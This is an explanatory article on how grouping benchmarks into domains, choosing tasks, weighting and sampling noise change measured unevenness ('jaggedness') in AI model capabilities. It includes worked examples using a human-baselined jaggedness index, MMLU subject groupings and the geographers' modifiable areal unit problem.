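# How the choice of domains and benchmarks shapes measured unevenness in AI capabilities

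## What measured unevenness is and how it is calculated

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, perform better at some tasks than others. A model can outscore most entrants in a selective mathematics competition and still do worse than ordinary internet users on puzzles made of coloured squares. Researchers call such a model uneven or "jagged", and some have proposed expressing the unevenness as a number. Before testing, they must decide how to group tasks into domains, such as mathematics or law, and which tests to include. Either decision can change the number even if the model stays the same.

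The word "jagged" comes from a study of office work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 improved the results of 758 management consultants on some tasks and worsened them on another that seemed about equally hard. The working paper, which appeared in September 2023 according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), named the boundary between these two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier". The experiment measured how people performed when working with a model, whereas later writers mostly apply the word to the model's own scores.

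Researchers still use "jaggedness" in different senses. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists four kinds in the literature: jaggedness across tasks, model sizes, amounts of reasoning effort and levels of problem complexity. The grouping of tasks matters mainly for the first kind, which covers a single model's strengths and weaknesses and how these change from one model generation to the next.

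### Items, benchmarks and domains

An item is a single question or task on which a model receives a score. A benchmark is a set of items and a rule for scoring them. A benchmark suite is the collection of benchmarks used to build a comparison or an index.

Claude Fable 5, a model from the company Anthropic, can serve as an example. In June 2026 Dataconomy's *Claude Fable 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Opus 4.8 Fallback)* (2026) listed its scores on eight benchmarks, using data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. (Dataconomy prints the scores for GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam without their decimal points.)

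| Benchmark | What the items are | Score | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software projects | 95.0% | Coding |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Jobs in a command-line terminal | 62.9% | Coding |
| SciCode | Programs for scientific problems | 60.2% | Coding |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 92.6% | Science and knowledge |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 53.3% | Science and knowledge |
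| Tau2 | Customer-service cases with software tools | 98.5% | General |
| LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 70.0% | General |
| IFBench | Following exact instructions | 63.5% | General |

A domain is a named group of items or benchmarks that receives one score. A domain taxonomy is the full list of domains, with the rule that assigns benchmarks to them. The right-hand column above shows one of many possible taxonomies. Under that taxonomy, with plain averages, Claude Fable 5 scores 72.7% in coding, 73.0% in science and knowledge, and 77.3% in the general domain. These three scores make up its capability profile.

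How to group evaluations into categories is not always obvious. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version of the firm's main index, which combines nine evaluations in four categories (Knowledge Work, Coding, Science and General), each weighted 25%. According to a breakdown by Sebastian Raschka, Terminal-Bench 4.0 is in Coding and Terminal-Bench-Science is in Science, although the latter's name would arguably fit either category. Artificial Analysis tests visual reasoning, speech input and multilingual performance separately from the index, so weakness in all three lowers a model's index score little or not at all.

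### Range, standard deviation and coefficient of variation

The simplest measure of spread is the range, the highest score minus the lowest. For the eight benchmarks above, it is 98.5 − 53.3 = 45.2 percentage points. The range uses only two of the eight scores, so a single unusual benchmark can greatly affect it.

The standard deviation uses every score. One takes the distance of each score from the mean, squares it, averages the squares and takes the square root:

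SD = √[ (1/N) · Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² ]

where N is the number of scores, xᵢ is one score and x̄ is their mean. Claude Fable 5's mean is 74.5% and its standard deviation is 16.8 points. Some authors divide by N − 1 instead of N, which gives 17.9. With eight scores that hardly matters. With two scores it raises the result by 41%, so a published figure for a very short list of tasks means little until one knows which formula produced it.

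The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, here 16.8 / 74.5 = 0.23. It allows comparison between a model that averages 40% and one that averages 80%, but its value depends on whether one counts correct answers or errors. If one counts errors in the same answers, the mean becomes 25.5%, the standard deviation stays at 16.8 points, and the coefficient rises to 0.66. The coefficient has no sensible meaning for scores that can be zero or negative, like those in the index described below.

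### Spread between domains, within a domain and between models

All of these measures apply to any list of scores, and much confusion comes from not saying which list was used. Between-domain spread is how much one model's domain scores differ from one another. Under the taxonomy in the table, this spread is small for Claude Fable 5. Its highest and lowest domain averages are 4.6 points apart, and the standard deviation across all its domain averages is 2.1 points. A reader who saw only the capability profile would think the model was fairly even.

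Within-domain spread is how far scores differ among the benchmarks or items inside one domain. Claude Fable 5's scores on three coding benchmarks range from 60.2% to 95.0%, a gap of 34.8 points that the 72.7% average doesn't show. Performance also varies within a benchmark, and a score of 95% doesn't show which items the model failed. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the common experience of a model answering one prompt correctly and a very similar one wrongly, with equal confidence, and notes that small changes in phrasing or formatting can flip the outcome.

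Differences between models' total scores show how closely developers are competing, but not how uneven each model's capabilities are. On 1 September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a total of 66 on its index, ahead of Claude Opus 5 (63), Claude Fable 5 (62), GPT-5.6 Sol (61) and Grok 4.6 (61). The five totals lie within five points of each other, but the two models with 61 may have quite different scores on individual benchmarks. The gaps between Claude Fable 5.1's own benchmark scores were far larger. Tabbit's *Artificial Analysis*, a summary of the same evaluation, gives it 59.1% on Humanity's Last Exam and 91.4% on a version of Terminal-Bench. Part of the contrast between these gaps and those between totals is due to arithmetic, because a total averages many scores and averages vary less than their components.

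### The jaggedness index

Another problem with measuring unevenness by raw percentages is that their spread reflects both the model's weaknesses and the difficulty of the tests. Claude Fable 5's lowest score in the table is 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, but that benchmark was designed to be extremely hard, and few people would come near 53%. Separating a model's weaknesses from the difficulty of the tests requires a common yardstick.

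Morris, Altman and colleagues use human performance as the baseline in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper from January 2026. They treat jaggedness as inherently human-centred, in that people perceive a model as jagged to the extent that its pattern of strengths differs from theirs. People's abilities are uneven too, so the baseline is an aggregate of many people, either typical adults or experts.

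The calculation begins with the model's score on a task, xᵢ. (A "task" in their example is a whole benchmark.) One subtracts the human mean μᵢ and divides by the human standard deviation σᵢ. The result, a z-score, is the number of human standard deviations by which the model lies above or below the average person:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Morris and colleagues next cap the z-scores, replacing anything above C with C and anything below −C with −C. They suggest C = 3. The cap is needed because some models are so far beyond people at certain tasks that a single z-score would outweigh the rest, and the z-score may be infinite where humans cannot do a task at all. Morris and colleagues concede that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary. It could instead be set at a recognisable human level, such as the 99th percentile (about 2.3), and a method that relies on medians would also reduce the influence of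 outliers.

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the capped z-scores across all N tasks:

J = √[ (1/N) · Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

where z′ᵢ is the capped z-score and z̄′ the mean of those values. J lies between 0 and C. A value of 0 means a perfectly smooth model, which need not be a good one: a system that is equally bad at everything, relative to people, also has J = 0. So does a system that exceeds the cap everywhere, however much its true margins over people vary. For two generations of a model, the change in J is the later value minus the earlier one, and a negative result indicates a smoother model.

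### The two-task example

Morris and colleagues apply this to Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. For mathematics, they use the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question contest. For visual reasoning, they use ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark where the test-taker works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

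| Model and benchmark | Human mean | Human SD | Model score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mathematics z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, which on a normal distribution corresponds to roughly the top 3% of the human comparison group. The visual z-score is (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02, roughly the bottom 16%. No z-score reaches the cap. With only two tasks, the standard deviation is half the distance between the two z-scores, so J = 1.50. The same steps give J = 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. Morris and colleagues interpret the change of −0.60 as Gemini's capabilities becoming smoother. The average z-score also rose, from 0.49 to 1.38.

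Nearly all the change came from the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where the score rose by 34 points, or 1.49 human standard deviations, between the two models. The AIME mathematics score rose by about one question, or 0.30 standard deviations. If only the AIME score had changed, J would have risen to 1.65.

J can also be above zero for reasons unrelated to ability. Full marks give a z-score of 2.50 on the AIME but 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, because the gap between the human average and the maximum score differs between the two tests. A model with full marks on both would therefore have J = 0.47. To reach J = 0 while solving every ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, it would have to miss more than three AIME questions.

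### Two groups of people

The human baselines in the example describe different populations. The MAA, the association that runs the AIME, invites at least the top 2.5% of students on one qualifying paper and at least the top 5% on another. The ARC-AGI-1 figures come from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which recruited workers aged 18 to 77 on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, paid them $10 and gave them five puzzles each, with three attempts per puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score of 1.99 therefore compares it with gifted school students, while its ARC-AGI-1 score of −1.02 compares it with a fairly ordinary sample of adults. If the mathematics baseline were also ordinary adults, both models' mathematics scores would probably reach the cap of 3, and J would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

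The puzzles also differ. LeGris and colleagues tested people on the public evaluation set, while the ARC Prize Foundation tests leading models on a semi-private set. The foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* describes the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles as the easier ones, so people would presumably average less than 64.2% on the semi-private puzzles. If they averaged ten points less, J would drop by 0.22 for each model, but the change between generations would remain −0.60.

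A mismatch in the standard deviation weakens the trend more. The formula uses the standard deviation among people, but the 22.8% that LeGris and colleagues report is the standard deviation among the 400 puzzles, which reflects how much they vary in difficulty. Participants varied more than that. Of them, 33.8% solved every evaluation puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none, which implies a standard deviation of at least 33.4 points. Luck inflates that figure, since nobody saw more than five puzzles. With 33.4 points in the formula, J falls from 1.34 to 0.98, a change of −0.36 instead of −0.60.

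Gemini 3 Pro still comes out smoother under each of these adjustments, but how much smoother is very uncertain. Better data would help, and a later Google DeepMind framework, summarised in *Import AI 450* (Clark, 2026), recommends collecting human baselines on the same tests that the AI system takes.

Even with ideal baselines, J would still depend on which tasks are included. Morris and colleagues call their two benchmarks illustrative and explicitly do not endorse them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) mentions tests of tool use, multilingual performance and long documents, all of which the example leaves out. A longer list might be based on human cognitive abilities, practical skills or the ways people actually use AI. Adding a third task could raise or lower J. It is therefore unclear how much of the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 is due to Gemini and how much to the choice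 of the AIME and ARC-AGI-1 as tests.

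## The arithmetic of grouping, counting and weighting tasks

A model's measured unevenness can change a great deal even when its score on each task stays the same. Grouping the scores into different domains can change it, and so can adding a task, counting one twice or giving some tasks more weight. These effects are easiest to see with a few made-up scores.

### Six scores in three domains

Suppose a model scores 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40 on six tasks. The mean is 65 and the standard deviation is 17.1. To shorten the profile, a researcher groups the tasks into three domains of two and reports the average for each domain.

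| Grouping | Domain averages | Between-domain SD | Within-domain SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (90, 80), (70, 60), (50, 40) | 85, 65, 45 | 16.3 | 5.0 |
| (90, 70), (80, 40), (60, 50) | 80, 60, 55 | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| (90, 40), (80, 50), (70, 60) | 65, 65, 65 | 0 | 17.1 |

Six tasks can be split into pairs in 15 ways. Across those 15 groupings, the between-domain standard deviation ranges from 0 to 16.3, with a median of 10.8. Someone who saw only the domain averages would call the model very uneven under the first grouping in the table and perfectly even under the last.

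The two right-hand columns are linked. Take one score x in domain d, and write x̄_d for that domain's average and x̄ for the overall average. The score's distance from the overall average has two parts:

x − x̄ = (x − x̄_d) + (x̄_d − x̄)

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus a cross term, 2(x − x̄_d)(x̄_d − x̄). Within one domain, x̄_d − x̄ is the same for every score, and the distances x − x̄_d add up to zero, so the cross terms cancel. Averaging over all N scores leaves

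total variance = Σ (n_d/N)(x̄_d − x̄)² + Σ (n_d/N) s_d²

where n_d is the number of scores in domain d and s_d is their standard deviation. The first sum is the between-domain variance and the second is the within-domain variance. For the first grouping in the table, 291.7 = 266.7 + 25.0. For the last, 291.7 = 0 + 291.7. Regrouping moves variance from one term to the other but can't change the total. (Only variances add up in this way. The standard deviations 16.3 and 5.0 do not sum to 17.1.)

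The variance of the eight benchmark scores given earlier for Claude Fable 5 can be split the same way. The total is 281.7, of which only 4.8, or 2%, lies between the coding, science and general domains. Ranking the scores and cutting the list into groups of three, three and two would put 97% of the variance between groups, but it would be hard to identify any of those groups as a domain.

If N scores are assigned to D domains at random, the expected between-domain share of the variance is (D − 1)/(N − 1). For eight benchmarks in three domains, that is 2/7, or 29%. The labels coding, science and general therefore separated Claude Fable 5's scores less well than random labels would on average, although eight scores are too few to conclude much. For 100 benchmarks in ten domains, the expected share is 9%, so the between-domain standard deviation is about 30% of the standard deviation among the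 benchmarks. A short list of broad domains will usually make a model look fairly even unless the domains happen to match its strengths and weaknesses.

This rule has an exception. The formula weights each domain by its number of tasks, but a published profile usually counts each domain once. Merging tasks with middle scores can then increase the reported spread. Suppose the researcher merges the four middle scores and keeps 90 and 40 as separate domains. The domain averages are 90, 65 and 40, and their unweighted standard deviation is 20.4, higher than the 17.1 for the six separate tasks. Weighting by domain size would give 14.4.

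### The same problem on maps

Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Census offices publish averages for areas whose boundaries could be redrawn, and the results of an analysis depend on where those boundaries lie. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, traces the discovery of some aspects of the problem to Gehlke and Biehl in 1934 and the name to Openshaw and Taylor in 1979. In their best-known demonstration, Openshaw and Taylor regrouped Iowa's 99 counties thousands of times. With only a few large zones, the correlation between the Republican vote and the share of elderly residents could be negative or almost perfectly positive, depending on the boundaries.

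The problem has two parts. The scale effect is the change in results when one merges small areas into larger ones. The zoning effect is the change in results when the boundaries move but the number of areas stays the same, or nearly so. UCGIS's *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, from a reference work on geographic information science, requires exactly the same number. For tasks, going from six separate tasks to three pairs is a change of scale, and switching from one set of pairs to another is a change of zoning.

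Wong illustrates both with Washington, D.C., which the 2000 census divided into 188 tracts and 433 smaller block groups. The standard deviation of the non-white share of the population is 0.3436 across block groups and 0.3270 across tracts, so merging block groups into tracts removes about 5% of it. The loss is small because neighbouring block groups tend to be alike, and merging identical ones would lose nothing. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) built a simulation experiment around how this loss depends on the similarity of neighbouring areas. Likewise, averaging the benchmarks in a domain loses little of the variation when their scores are similar, but a lot when they are as far apart as Claude Fable 5's in coding.

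Zoning is less predictable, and Wong notes that one can't tell in advance which way a result will move when the boundaries change. In Washington, the average non-white share is 72.4% across tracts and 56.1% across the 27 zip code areas, while the citywide share is 69.2%. Much of the difference comes from counting each area once, however many people live there. Averages weighted by population would be 69.2% for any set of areas that covered the same residents.

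According to *Designing Zoning Systems for representation of socio-economic data*, there is "almost an infinity of alternative maps" even if the data and the cartography stay the same. Grouping tasks into domains allows even more freedom, because map zones usually have to be contiguous, while a domain can include any benchmarks that its name seems to fit. Just eight benchmarks can be grouped in 4,140 ways, from one domain containing all eight to eight domains of one benchmark each.

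How much this matters depends on what one wants to know. Wong reports that some scholars do not consider the scale effect a problem, because different processes operate at different levels and the results should differ. That argument applies quite well to AI models, since a model can be even across broad fields and uneven within each of them, and both figures are then correct. It does not resolve the zoning problem, where two taxonomies with equally broad domains give different answers to what looks like the same question. Wong knows of no general solution, but describes researchers repeating the analysis with several sets of boundaries and reporting the range of results. For a model, this would mean publishing the between-domain spread under several plausible taxonomies.

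*A Fractal Perspective on Scale in Geography* (2015) treats the smallest unit as the most accurate. In a benchmark, the smallest unit is a single item or a domain with few items, and using units that small creates another difficulty.

### Noise in small domains

A score on a finite number of questions is only an estimate of accuracy. If a model would answer a proportion p of all possible questions in a domain correctly, and a benchmark samples n of them independently, the score has a standard error of

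SE = √[ p(1 − p)/n ]

With p = 0.8 and n = 100, that is √(0.16/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

If a model's true accuracy is exactly 80% in each of 57 domains and it is tested on 100 questions per domain, its 57 scores will scatter around 80% with a standard deviation of about 4 points. The highest and lowest of 57 draws from a normal distribution are about 4.6 standard deviations apart on average, so the expected gap between the best and worst scores is about 18 points. A typical profile would show a best domain near 89% and a worst one near 71%. A reader could easily mistake the lowest score for a real weakness, even though the model is equally accurate in every domain.

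Pooling the same 5,700 questions into four domains of 1,425 lowers the standard error to 1.1 points. The highest and lowest of four draws are on average only about 2.1 standard deviations apart, so the expected range is about 2 points. Most of the reduction comes from the larger samples, and the rest from having fewer domains. Ranges from taxonomies with different numbers of domains are therefore not comparable, even when the questions are the same. The standard deviation across domains is also affected by sample size, but it depends only slightly, if at all, on the number of domains.

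Sampling noise and true differences between domains are independent, so their variances add up, and one can subtract the noise. Let S² be the variance of the D domain scores, calculated by dividing by D − 1, and let p̂_d be the score in domain d on n_d questions. An estimate of the true variance between domains is

τ̂² = S² − (1/D) Σ p̂_d(1 − p̂_d)/(n_d − 1)

The second term is the average sampling variance, about 16 squared points for domains of 100 questions with scores near 80%. An observed standard deviation of 8 points becomes √(64 − 16) = 6.9, and one of 5 points becomes √(25 − 16) = 3. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the usual practice is to report zero, meaning that the data show no differences beyond chance.

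The correction works best with many domains. When only four domains of 1,425 questions have equal true accuracy, chance can easily produce a standard deviation anywhere from 0.3 to 1.9 points, so subtracting the average variance of 1.1 leaves a very rough estimate. The formula also assumes that questions are independent. If ten questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads it may miss all ten, and the formula then understates the noise. Finally, the formula treats the questions as a sample from a larger pool. Someone who cares only about those particular questions should subtract only the variation between repeated runs of the model, which is usually smaller.

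Noise can also make a newer model look much more even than its predecessor when both are perfectly even. If true accuracy rises from 80% to 95% in all 57 domains, and each domain has 100 questions, the standard error of a domain score falls from 4 to 2.2 points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest scores then shrinks from about 18 points to about 10.

The two-task example of Morris and colleagues has the same weakness, since the AIME has only 15 questions. If we treat those 15 as a sample of possible AIME questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 13.20 has a standard error of about 1.3 questions. That is 0.36 human standard deviations, which is larger than Gemini 3 Pro's improvement of 0.30. Both models faced the same questions, so the comparison between them is probably more reliable than this suggests. But a different year's exam could well have given a different gap.

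### Adding a third task

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of a model's scores, with each score measured in human standard deviations from the human mean. On mathematics and visual reasoning, J fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The table shows what J would have been if Morris and colleagues had included a third task on which both models got the same score, for four possible values of that score.

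| Both models' z-score on the third task | J, Gemini 2.5 Pro | J, Gemini 3 Pro | Change in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.42 | 0.80 | −0.62 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.99 | −0.26 |
| −1 | 1.41 | 1.34 | −0.07 |
| −2 | 1.70 | 1.76 | +0.06 |

If both models score −2 on a third task, the conclusion reverses and Gemini appears to have become slightly more jagged. The reversal occurs at a score of about −1.5. Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor on both original tasks, which raised its average and left the unchanged third score further below it. At −2, this effect outweighs the narrower gap between mathematics and visual reasoning.

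The third task is hypothetical, but successive generations of language models may well perform far below ordinary adults at some physical or perceptual task. Whether to include such a task depends on what one thinks the model is for. A developer of a text assistant might leave it out, while someone measuring progress towards human-like general intelligence would probably include it. They could then report opposite trends from the same two models without either making a mistake.

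### Entering a task twice

Suppose instead that the list contains mathematics twice and visual reasoning once. Nobody would enter the identical test twice on purpose, but a suite might well include two years of the same contest, or two coding benchmarks that reward nearly the same skill. When a list contains just two different values, z₁ and z₂, its standard deviation is

J = |z₁ − z₂| · √[ w(1 − w) ]

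where w is the share of entries equal to z₁. With one entry each, w = 1/2 and J is half the gap. With mathematics entered twice, w = 2/3 and the multiplier falls from 0.50 to 0.47. Gemini 2.5 Pro's J drops from 1.50 to 1.42 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.91 to 0.86, so the change between generations shrinks from −0.60 to −0.56. These are small effects, but they grow. With nine mathematics entries and one for visual reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro's J would be 0.90, lower than Gemini 3 Pro's on the original list.

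In longer lists, duplicating an extreme score usually increases the spread, and duplicating a middling one reduces it. Among the six scores from 90 to 40, adding a second 90 raises the standard deviation from 17.1 to 18.1, while adding a second 70 instead lowers it to 15.9.

Averaging the two mathematics entries first, and treating the result as one task, restores J to 1.50. This is sensible when the entries measure the same thing. If they do not, the average hides a real difference, as in the six-task example. Whether two benchmarks should count as one task or two therefore depends on how similar they are, which their names may not reliably show.

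### Equal weights, item weights and use weights

Duplicating a task gives it extra weight in an average, and every average has weights, even if nobody chose them. Suppose a model scores 90% on 900 mathematics questions and 50% on 100 law questions. Its average is 86% if every question counts equally, but 70% if the two subjects count equally.

| Weighting | Mathematics | Law | Average | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
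| Equal for each domain | 50% | 50% | 70% | 20.0 |
| By number of items | 90% | 10% | 86% | 12.0 |
| By use, at a firm that mostly asks about law | 20% | 80% | 58% | 16.0 |

Weighting every question equally gives more weight to domains with more questions, and the number of questions often reflects how easy they were to collect or write. Weighting domains equally avoids this, but the result then depends on how the domains are divided. If law is one of two domains, splitting it into contracts, crime and tax raises its total weight from 50% to 75%. Weighting domains by use measures how well the model does the work that a particular user gives it, so the result will differ between a law firm and a school.

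Existing evaluations weight tasks differently. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* observes that GLUE, an early suite of language tests, gives its tasks roughly equal weight. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers to their own prompts, comes closer to weighting tasks by use, because common kinds of request appear more often. However, those requests come from the site's visitors, who may not resemble a company's employees. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a model's benchmarked profile with the profile its users perceive. A large difference may mean that the benchmarks represent real tasks poorly, or that users are bad at prompting the model.

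### Why users might meet more errors than a benchmark reports

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans, gives a theoretical reason to expect that equal weighting overstates a model's performance. Gans places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI system has the correct answer at certain points on the line. It interpolates between these points, and its answers become less reliable the further a task lies from the nearest one.

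Suppose the gap between two known points has length X. At a distance d from one end, the variance of the system's error is d(X − d)/X, which is zero at the ends and highest in the middle. The average variance over the gap is X/6, so it grows in proportion to the gap's length.

Gans illustrates the consequence with a bridge that has spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge covers 20% of the distance on the short span and 80% on the long one, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A benchmark that tests every gap equally reflects the 5-metre average, while a user whose tasks fall anywhere along the line faces the 6.8-metre one.

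In general, a user lands in a gap with a probability proportional to its length, so the average length the user meets is E[X²]/E[X], where E stands for the average over all gaps. If CV is the coefficient of variation of the gap lengths, the two average error variances are

benchmark: E[X]/6

user: (1 + CV²) · E[X]/6

For the bridge, CV = 3/5 = 0.6 and the ratio is 1.36. In Gans's baseline case the known points lie at random along the line with constant density, which makes the standard deviation of the gaps equal to their mean. Then CV = 1, and users meet twice the average error variance that the benchmark reports. (Error variance here is the expected squared error of a numerical answer. The factor of two does not mean twice as many wrong answers.)

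Weighting also affects the measured unevenness. In the baseline case, the standard deviation of the local error variance is about 1.5 times as high for users as for the benchmark. The mean increases by a larger factor, so the coefficient of variation falls from 1.18 for the benchmark to 0.89 for users. Users therefore encounter more absolute unevenness than the benchmark shows, but less relative to the mean.

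Whether a system becomes less uneven as it improves also depends on the measure. Gans represents a larger or better-trained system as one with more known points. Doubling the density of these points halves the average gap between them and the standard deviation of the local error variance, so unevenness falls in absolute terms. But the coefficient of variation does not change, because long gaps remain just as long relative to the average.

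### When the factor of two fails

The factor of two depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption in the baseline case | Result if it does not hold |
|---|---|
| Known points lie at random with constant density | With evenly spaced points the factor is 1. If a few gaps are extremely long, it can be far above 2 or even infinite. |
| The benchmark gives each gap equal weight | If it samples tasks evenly along the line, as users do, the factor is 1. |
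| Users' tasks fall evenly along the line | The factor depends on where their tasks concentrate, and can be below 1. |
| The correct answers follow a random walk, so average error variance grows in proportion to gap length | Faster growth raises the factor and slower growth lowers it. |
| Tasks differ along one dimension | Users still land more often in large empty regions, but the factor need not be 1 + CV². |

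The factor depends on the random-walk assumption. If the known points still lay at random, the factor would be 3 if the average error variance in a gap grew with the square of the gap's length, and 1 if it were the same in every gap. The second case is plausible. Gans considers a "reasoning" mode in which the system does extra work on a task, which puts a ceiling on the error in the longest gaps. The closer most tasks are to that ceiling, the closer the factor is to 1.

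The assumption about where users' tasks fall is probably the hardest to defend. It implies that wide gaps contain both the most tasks and the worst performance, but developers have good reasons to train their systems on the tasks people request most. A later version of the theory, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), replaces the fixed factor with a more general condition, under which losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

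The condition is easy to check for a benchmark that weights D domains equally. If e_d is the error rate in domain d and u_d the share of use that falls there, the difference between the error rate in use and the benchmark's is

Σ (u_d − 1/D) · e_d

A benchmark that weights domains equally understates an organisation's error rate if the organisation uses the model more in domains where errors are more common. If a model has error rates of 10% and 30% in two domains, its benchmark error rate is 20%. An organisation with 80% of its tasks in the better domain would have an error rate of 14%, and one with 80% in the worse domain would have 26%. Without data on use, one can't tell whether the benchmark overstates or understates an organisation's error rate.

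Gans therefore recommends that providers report performance by task category, so that organisations can apply their own weights. Where no usage data exist, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* suggests publishing the coefficient of variation of error rates across domains. A high value means that the performance users experience could differ a lot from the average, but doesn't show by how much.

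Reweighting can only correct for differences between categories. Suppose the 50% score in law comes from 90% on summarising contracts and 10% on finding precedents, with equal numbers of questions. A firm that uses the model only to find precedents will see 10% accuracy, but its reweighted score will be 50%, because the law score averages the two tasks.

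## The same scores regrouped: MMLU subjects, BIG-bench categories and HELM scenarios

Three of the best-known benchmark suites divide language models' abilities differently. MMLU puts each question in one subject and each subject in one broad area. BIG-bench lets contributors attach several keywords to a task. HELM describes each test by its task, kind of text and language. Enough scores have been published for all three to show how much the measured spread depends on the grouping.

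### MMLU's 57 subjects and four areas

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for medical licensing exams. The list of subjects partly reflects what those sources offered. For example, psychology appears at high-school and professional level, while physics appears at high-school and college level and as a third subject called conceptual physics.

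Hendrycks and colleagues assigned each subject to one of four areas: humanities, social sciences, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and "Other". "Other" holds subjects that fit nowhere else or that lacked thousands of free questions, so it combines professional medicine with marketing and accounting. They put law in the humanities.

The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, looked far more uneven across subjects than across areas.

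| Level of grouping | Lowest score | Highest score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 subjects | 26% (college chemistry) | 69% (US foreign policy) | 43 points |
| Four areas | 36.7% (STEM) | 50.4% (social sciences) | 13.7 points |

The standard deviation across the four areas, calculated from the published averages, is 5.6 points. Part of the larger range across subjects is sampling noise, since many subjects have only 100 to 200 test questions, while each area has over 3,000.

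The area averages also hide some odd results. GPT-3 scored 35.0% in college mathematics but 29.9% in elementary mathematics, and both count towards STEM. In the humanities, two of the 13 subjects, professional law and moral scenarios, account for 52% of the test questions. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the area averages by number of questions, so GPT-3's especially poor results in these two subjects pull down its humanities score. That score, 40.8%, is therefore a weaker measure of performance in history or philosophy than its name suggests.

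Smaller versions of GPT-3 looked much more even. The next largest scored between 24.3% and 27.1% in the four areas, a range of 2.8 points, because it was close to the 25% expected from guessing. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) describes the same pattern in Gopher and Chinchilla, two DeepMind model families. Versions with 7 billion parameters were near chance in all four areas. The largest versions improved most in the humanities and social sciences and least in STEM. The spread between areas can therefore be wider in a better model simply because the earlier model scored near chance in all of them.

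### The same comparison for newer models

Scores near the maximum also leave little room for areas to differ. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) note in *MMLU-Pro* that GPT-4 reached 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023 and that most leading models still scored 86% to 87% over a year later. Comparing how uneven current models are requires a harder test.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports the accuracy of six models on four-option questions, by research area. Its table is structured like MMLU's and includes a question count for each area, so readers can merge areas and recalculate the spread. GPT-5.4's accuracy ranges from 76.9% in medicine to 89.7% in environmental science.

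Suppose we merge the eight named areas into three groups: life sciences (biology, medicine and neuroscience), physical sciences (physics, chemistry and materials science) and AI. Environmental science could reasonably go into either of the first two. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest score for three of the models, with each question weighted equally within a group. (It leaves out 58 questions that the source labels "Other".)

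| Grouping | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight research areas | 19.7 | 19.8 | 12.8 |
| Three groups, environmental science with physical sciences | 10.9 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Three groups, environmental science with life sciences | 10.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

Moving environmental science to the life sciences roughly halves the range for GPT-5.4, raises it by 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and leaves it unchanged for GPT-4o. Environmental science is the best area for both newer models, and it had been raising the score of GPT-5.4's highest group and Claude Sonnet 4.5's lowest.

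The comparison between generations is more consistent. GPT-5.4 is more even than GPT-4o, its much older predecessor, under all three groupings. But the range falls by 35% across eight areas, 64% under the first set of three groups and 82% under the second, so reporting only one of these figures could be very misleading about the size of the change.

These spreads also contain noise. For GPT-5.4, the standard deviation across the eight areas is 3.5 points (dividing by N − 1). Subtracting the sampling variance expected from the question counts leaves a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The final gap in the table, 2.0 points, is small enough to be due to chance.

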